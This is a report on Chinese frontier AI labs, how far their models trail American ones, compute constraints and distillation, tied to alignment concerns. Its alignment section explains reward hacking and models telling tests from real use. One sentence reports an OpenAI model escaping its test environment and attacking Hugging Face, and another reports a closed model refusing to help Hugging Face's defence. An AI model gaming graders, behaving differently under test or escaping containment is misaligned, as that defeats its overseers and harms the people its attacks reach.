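# Chinese AI development and its relevance to long-term alignment research

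## Chinese frontier AI and the alignment problem

Chinese companies and research institutes build AI models that trail the best American ones by months, and they release many of them for anyone to download. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how to do that reliably. Until recently, almost everyone who might have to solve this problem first worked for a few companies in San Francisco and London. Now a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, could also come from Beijing or Hangzhou, and many of the people thinking about how to make advanced AI safe did not plan for that.

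### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest Chinese models have more than two trillion of them. An automatic procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights in two main stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

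In pretraining, developers train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text.

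Reinforcement learning then makes the model useful. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is sometimes a person, or a second model trained to predict people's ratings. For mathematics and programming, it is usually an automatic check that the answer matches a known solution or that the program passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability increasingly come from this later stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

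Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same skill. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used worked solutions from its R1 model to improve other models this way. In one case this reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting pretraining.

### Why alignment is unsolved

The score in reinforcement learning is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course. The agent steered into a lagoon and went round in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

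Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A language model can do this when it is rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Instead of writing a correct program, it can write one that recognises those particular tests and returns the expected answers, and the grader cannot distinguish between the two.

Developers can easily spot a circling boat and repair the scoring, but flaws are harder to detect in more difficult work. A person who could not have written a proof or a large piece of software is a poor judge of whether it contains a trick, and a system more capable than all its overseers would routinely produce such work. Even with better grading, a model that training has given the aim of helping people behaves the same, while it is being graded, as one that helps only to get high marks. Developers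 cannot yet reliably identify the difference from the weights, and they cannot count on tests to reveal it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

With today's systems, such failures usually result in bad code or a false answer. Alignment researchers worry mostly about future systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system.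 If this happened with a misaligned system, nobody could fix the scoring and try again.

Chinese developers use the term AGI too, but emphasize it less. In July 2026, several China specialists attended China's main AI conference, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Alvin Graylin writes that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

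### The main developers

Seven companies matter most. More than a hundred models were on show at the 2025 conference, but Graylin found that the number had fallen sharply by the 2026 conference.

| Developer | Ownership | Latest main model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund; now partly state-owned | V4-Pro (August 2026); the smaller V4.1-Flash is newer | V4.1-Flash open |
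| Alibaba (Qwen) | E-commerce and cloud group with shares traded in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed; some smaller models open |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Beijing start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Public company, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Promised, but withheld at launch |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Privately held; founded TikTok | Doubao series | Main models closed as of early 2026 |
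| Tencent (Hy) | Public company, listed in Hong Kong; owner of WeChat | Hy4 (November 2026) | Open |
| MiniMax | Public company, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | M3 series | Earlier M2 open |

The last column shows how most of these companies differ from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers send it requests, so the developer can watch for misuse, update the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this with copies that people have already downloaded.

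Moonshot has gone furthest in publishing its best work. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 at launch, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Tencent followed on 20 November by releasing the weights of its flagship, Hy4 (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026).

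Alibaba, by contrast, launched its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max that same week as a closed model, unlike earlier flagships in the series, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The company still publishes smaller models, such as August's Qwen3.8-Flash, which Deccan Chronicle covers in *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

Zhipu falls between the two. It opened GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers on 23 November but, in a statement quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), promised the weights only after "necessary safety hardening". Anyone can still download its predecessor from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Zhipu has also announced that a much larger model will follow soon, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) from the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). Investors valued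 the company at about $80 billion in August, ten times its value when it listed in January, according to *市值暴涨10倍后，“大模型第一股”又憋了个大招* (2026) from the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng).

DeepSeek, which is better known abroad than the other six, has had a quieter year. It released the finished V4-Pro in August to regain ground on domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). V4.1-Flash followed in September under a licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). As of mid-November, the newest model on DeepSeek's release list was an October update of V4.1-Flash. Graylin writes that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, that its valuation rests on the expectation of state backing, and that it intends to keep publishing its weights.

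It is hard to say how long the other labs will keep their models open. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's retreat as a business decision. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three possible explanations for the discrepancy: the labs had not heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

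### Institutes and state bodies

By most accounts, companies do the smaller part of the safety work in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute under Zhou Bowen, trains its own open-weight models and runs OpenCompass, a large platform for testing other developers' models. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection as Graylin, considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. He also considers its position awkward, because it develops models and sells services but might one day judge its competitors. He finds little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to their models before release.

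The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit institute that opened in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city government. It built some of China's first large models and has since hosted meetings between Chinese and Western safety researchers. The similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng Yi's group studies catastrophic and existential risks, is a separate body. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that does not build models, tracks Chinese safety research and policy for readers abroad and connects the Chinese and foreign safety communities. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

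Several agencies in Beijing share responsibility for governing AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most direct control over developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register many public chatbots with it and assess them before launch. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the tests for these assessments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and oversees CAICT, a research academy that also drafts standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets rules for ethical review. Beijing typically divides responsibility for strategic technologies this way, Triolo argues, and foreign observers who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question.

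### The word anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. TC260 has published two documents with *anquan* in their titles. One usually appears in English as the "AI Safety Governance Framework" and the other as "Basic Security Requirements" for generative AI.

Triolo writes that "safety" in Chinese AI policy has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control or to attacks with cyber or biological weapons. People close to the regulators told Graylin that the working definition is security and information control, which in practice means that chatbots must avoid politically sensitive topics. Both authors see some change. President Xi Jinping spoke at the conference about keeping AI safe and controllable, and Triolo saw this as a sign that outsiders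 should take the Chinese safety community seriously.

The ambiguity of *anquan* makes Chinese statements hard for outsiders to interpret. Zhipu says it will open GLM-5.4 to outside software once it has completed an *anquan* assessment. That assessment could test for dangerous hacking skills, check that the model gives approved answers about Chinese history, or do both. The number of Chinese papers, laws or speeches that mention "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence of concern about alignment until someone has checked what they contain.

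### How Chinese development could affect alignment

The most direct effect would be on timing. More developers mean more researchers, money and published methods, which could bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to solve alignment first, though how much sooner is uncertain. A company that only reproduces what others did months earlier does not itself bring the first superintelligence closer, but it could do so indirectly if American companies speed up in response or build on its published techniques.

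Rivalry also affects how much time, computing power and staff a developer devotes to reducing risk instead of gaining capability. A company well ahead can spend a few extra months on testing, but one with a competitor close behind may lose its lead by doing so. Some of the Chinese contacts who spoke to Graylin used a similar argument to criticize US export controls on chips, saying that the controls leave their labs short of computing power and so more likely to neglect safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Graylin also found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, which gives little reason to expect that they would use extra chips for it.

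Open weights let people use capable models without a developer's supervision. Some will remove the safeguards. Others will use the models to defend against cyberattacks, or for alignment research that requires access to a model's internals, which closed models don't provide. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its defence after an American closed model refused to help, as Kristy Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues.

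China could also contribute to alignment research. It trains a large share of the world's machine-learning researchers, and an alignment method that works there will work elsewhere. Graylin left the conference with the impression that loss of control is largely absent from the labs' priorities, while Triolo was impressed by how fast the field had matured. They were mostly looking at different groups: Graylin at the companies, which train the strongest models, and at regulators, and Triolo at institutes.

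Finally, whether a slowdown can last may depend on Chinese developers. Many proposals for surviving the arrival of superintelligence involve deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. American companies or their government could slow down alone only for about as long as their lead lasts. After that, they would need China to slow down too, and some way to check that it had. Loke reads Beijing's emphasis on openness as an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. If that is right, China's leaders may have less reason to refuse a slowdown than Washington tends to assume, but they may also see little need for one.

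## How far Chinese models trail the frontier

In 2026, informed observers put the best Chinese models from a couple of weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. They were mostly looking at the same few models, but they disagreed because they used different tests and different rules for when one model has caught up with another. Some were also comparing open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

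### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between Chinese and frontier models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Models tend to approach full marks on any one benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch, and after that the benchmark can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

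The index borrows a technique from exam research called item response theory. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a small difference in capability changes the score a lot. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. On this scale, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, has about 126 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

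To get from scores to months, Epoch does the following for each day:

1. It takes the highest score that any Chinese model has reached by that day.
2. It finds the last day on which the best American model was no better than that, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.
3. It counts the time between those two days.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the scores that Epoch AI published that May, the model has 151.60 points, ahead of the best models from Alibaba (150.16) and Zhipu (149.94). The best American models had stayed near 150 from the release of GPT-5 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which has 153.45 points. That is 1.85 points above Kimi K2.6, too large a difference to count the two as equal. Chinese models therefore trailed the frontier by 153 days, or about five months, on 20 April.

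The gap between Chinese models and the frontier grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model appears, and then it drops, so Epoch reports an average. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average was seven months. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

The scores are less exact than two decimal places suggest. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, while by its calculation the world's best score has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores also change when Epoch adds results and refits the index. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than two points below OpenAI's o3, a model from April of that year. By May 2026 the difference had shrunk to 0.8 points, which counts as a tie, although neither model had changed.

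### The main estimates

Until recently, Epoch got similar results whether it compared Chinese models with American ones or open models with closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed. These groupings no longer match as closely. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so it counts as a Chinese model but not as an open one, and Amazon has an open-weight model, Ergo, that competes with the Chinese ones.

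The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. The table includes results from CAISI (2026) and from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It also includes results from two private sources that have updated their figures since the summer, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). DeepSeek's estimate from its V4 technical report is included too, along with a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

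| Source | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Countries, general capability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford | March 2026 | Countries, votes on Arena | 2.7 per cent |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Countries, general capability (DeepSeek V4) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed, general capability | 4 months on average |
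| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed, cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Open and closed, general capability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

The two organisations used different tests, so the two cybersecurity rows don't necessarily show that the gap widened between July and October. The gap narrowed on UK AISI's tests, where it had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

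### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch's 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months depends partly on how it defines a tie. Epoch recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled scores, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those runs. That is lenient, since a model can pass while probably being worse. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the gap would be six months. Epoch also found that open models were eight points behind on average. At 14 points a year, that is almost seven months of progress, so four months looks like the low end of what the data support.

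Stanford's 2.7 per cent sounds like almost no gap at all. The figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 39 points. Arena's points work like chess ratings, and a model that is d points ahead should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model is expected to win about 56 per cent of votes, where 50 would be a tie. The percentage lead of 2.7 per cent means little, because it depends on where Arena's scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce it to 1.6 per cent without changing the expected share of votes.

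A win rate of 56 per cent is also consistent with a gap of several months. Many visitors ask questions that older models already answered well, so a stronger model has little chance to give a noticeably better answer. In the same spring, CAISI found that the best Chinese model it had tested was eight months behind the frontier.

The choice of tests matters more than either of these. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, though DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap. CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On most of the public benchmarks, V4 came close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96 for GPT-5.5, and both models got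 near full marks in three mathematics competitions. The gap was wider on two tests that were wholly or partly private. V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46 against 79 on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

One likely cause is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. They can train on similar tasks, or the test questions can leak into the training text. A held-out test, whose questions the developer has never seen, is much harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

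American developers also tune their models to public benchmarks, so tuning distorts the gap only if Chinese developers do it more. Epoch considers that plausible for open-weight developers. But tuning can't explain all of CAISI's result, because V4 also trailed on a public benchmark. It scored 32 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. Long, difficult tasks seem to reveal a weakness that exam-style questions miss.

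CAISI's work needs checking because it belongs to a government that would like to be ahead. It chose its benchmarks before it had any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its later findings don't all favour the American side. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model, released in June, matches GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall and Opus 4.6 from February in cybersecurity, which are gaps of about six and four months. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would mean a gap of two months at most.

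Testers also have to limit how much computing a model may use. Models read and write in short pieces of text called tokens, and they often do better on long tasks when they can use more of them. CAISI gave every model the same token budget, for example a million for each PortBench task, but the price of a token varies widely between models. UK AISI ran a simulated attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about seventy with DeepSeek's model. For tasks where failed attempts do no harm, Chinese models probably trail by less when compared at equal cost than at equal tokens, though extra attempts help less if a model always gets stuck at the same step. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated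 the open models, because it did not adapt its test setup to them.

### Kimi K3

Estimates of the gap differed most in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

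Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old, so the results suggested that Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), examines Moonshot's choice of benchmarks. Twelve tested vision and another twelve tested the ability to carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. None tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and there was little serious mathematics.

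Some independent results were as favourable as Moonshot's own. Kimi K3 came first on Arena's ranking for building web pages with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). By the formula above, voters should prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index.

Kimi K3 compared less well with American models on harder and less familiar tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The British and American governments' evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability a week after it was announced. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against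 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators also asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The set of tests was small, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

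The most useful comparison in scaling01's article uses the dates when American models scored just below and just above Kimi K3 on two indexes. By this measure, Kimi K3 trails by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index, where scaling01 calculated its score as 155.5. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3's strongest areas. Epoch's index also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch's index is the better guide for questions about superintelligence, which concern general capability more than everyday usefulness.

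The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that this preliminary score lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which suggests that Kimi K3 continued the earlier rate of progress. However, the range around the score is 154 to 158, so a modest acceleration is possible.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Willison reports that Moonshot's own results put it roughly level with Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At launch it was three points below the top of the Intelligence Index. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models there by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap presumably grew because newer American models had raised the top score. A comparison made on the day a Chinese model comes out therefore shows the gap at its smallest. Raschka's figure of 93 days, counted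 in early December, is less affected by this.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American developers don't always release their strongest models, for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low as a result. The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got access on 7 April. scaling01 estimates from Anthropic's figures that it would score about 161 on Epoch's index, well above the 155.5 that Kimi K3 reached in July.

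Epoch's method measures the time since American models were at the level that Chinese models have now. A forward-looking gap is the time that Chinese developers will need to reach the level that American models have now. scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and expected them to reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. Moonshot's steeper trend alone gave a date of 23 December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview. Both estimates of the forward-looking gap were much longer than the five months that Kimi K3's score implied.

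UK AISI has a similar reservation about its own result. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the cyber skills of models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. Chinese developers matched the earlier, slower progress in four to seven months, but that doesn't show that they will match those jumps as quickly.

How much to add for unreleased models is a matter of judgement. Chinese developers presumably have stronger models in training too, so counting only the American ones would exaggerate the hidden lead. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could hide another month of their lead.

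### What the gap tells a forecaster

Most of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with released Chinese models trailing the frontier by four to eight months in general capability, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may be slightly closer. Someone who expects American companies to build superintelligence in 2028 therefore can't assume that nobody in China will be near it in 2029. But Epoch's index shows no sign that Chinese developers are about to catch up.

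The gap is little help in predicting when the first superintelligence will arrive, because that depends on how fast the leading developer moves. A follower could be six months behind whether the leader takes two years or twenty.

Adding six months to a forecast for an American superintelligence gives a date for a Chinese one only if both sides keep moving at the same speed, and recursive self-improvement could change that. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven points behind an American one on Epoch's index and both gain 14 points a year. The gap is six months, whether it is measured backward (how long ago the American developer was at the Chinese developer's current level) or forward (how long the Chinese developer will take to reach the American developer's current level). Now suppose the American developer's AI starts to do much of its research and doubles its speed to 28 points a year,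 while the Chinese developer continues at 14. After a year, the distance is 21 points. Epoch reports the backward gap, which would greatly understate the change because it grows only from six months to nine, while the forward gap grows from six months to 18.

The reverse could happen if the Chinese developer automated its research soon afterwards, or if American progress slowed. The relevant skill here is AI research, and an average over many subjects could overstate or understate the gap in that skill. Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking and difficult mathematics, but it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that let researchers run experiments quickly on their chips.

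## What sets the size of the gap

Chinese developers are four to eight months behind their American rivals. They have several times less computing power, which alone should put them further behind, but they make up part of the difference by learning from whoever is ahead, through papers, staff and the outputs of American models. Both the shortage of computing power and the ways they learn from others changed considerably in 2026.

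### Chips

Large models need chips that few companies can design and even fewer can manufacture, and the US exploits this through export controls. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to China, and similar rules cover chipmaking machines. The controls also apply to foreign factories that depend on American technology. Under the newest version, a factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under the controls, and has few ways to show otherwise (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese designers therefore can't simply order their best chips from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading manufacturer.

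Chinese developers can buy Chinese chips or the foreign ones that Washington allows, though the limits have changed repeatedly. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei tries to compensate by joining up to 8,192 of them into a single system. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a poor way to cut the cost of answering users. Engineers also lose time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Chinese contacts thought it would take about five years to produce a usable domestic version of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

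Chinese developers have therefore trained frontier models largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Companies that could not legally buy these chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced chips. Existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Most models that Chinese developers release this winter will have finished training before then, so any effect on the gap should appear later in 2027.

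Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The November rule also requires licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there pass chips on to China. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into one suspected route through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

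Estimates of the resulting shortage vary. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk puts the ratio between the rest of the world and China at 10 or 12 to one, counting rented capacity.

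The difference between individual companies can be larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This comparison exaggerates the difference between the United States and China, because MiniMax and Zhipu were small start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance have much more money.

### Why fewer chips slow research

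AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for the training runs that produce finished models. To test a new idea, researchers train small models with and without it, then repeat the test on larger ones, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Other ideas help more as models grow, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A developer that can run only small tests may therefore underrate the best ideas.

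A company with a tenth as many chips as its rivals can hire excellent researchers, but they will spend more of their time waiting to run experiments. Automating research does not remove this limit, because an automated researcher is a model that needs computing power both to run and to test its ideas. The company also needs that power to serve its paying customers.

A shortage of computing power encourages developers to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and makes a speculative guess of ten times that for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched. But o1 was the first model of its kind, and whoever came second could use much less computation. Epoch sees no sign that developers short of computing power find new methods faster in general. Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models,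 and both companies had plenty of computing power.

### Copying methods

A follower does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and often needs only to know that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published few details at first. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

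Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying can offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. A developer that learned every detail of a new American model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the American company continued to advance. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently does not remove the need for experiments. Copying also happens in both directions, and Chinese methods are easier to copy because Chinese developers are more open.

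China has no general shortage of researchers. In a sample of authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But American companies have an advantage in hiring China's best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay.

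### Distillation

Chinese developers also train on what American models produce. To distil a skill, such as programming, a developer typically does the following:

1. It collects thousands or millions of tasks that require the skill.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning where it can get it.
3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly formatted.
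4. It trains its own model, the student, to make the saved answers more likely, one token at a time.

The teacher can also write new tasks for the student or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, but a customer of a closed model normally sees only the finished text.

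Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (about 16.6 million when the separate counts for each company are added up) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

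| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
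| SenseTime | None | No total; bought transcripts from resellers |

An exchange can be a short question or part of a long programming session, so the counts are only a rough guide to how much anyone learned.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the answers for training. If so, anyone testing either company's model through its online service at the time could have been scoring Claude instead. Evaluators who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this problem.

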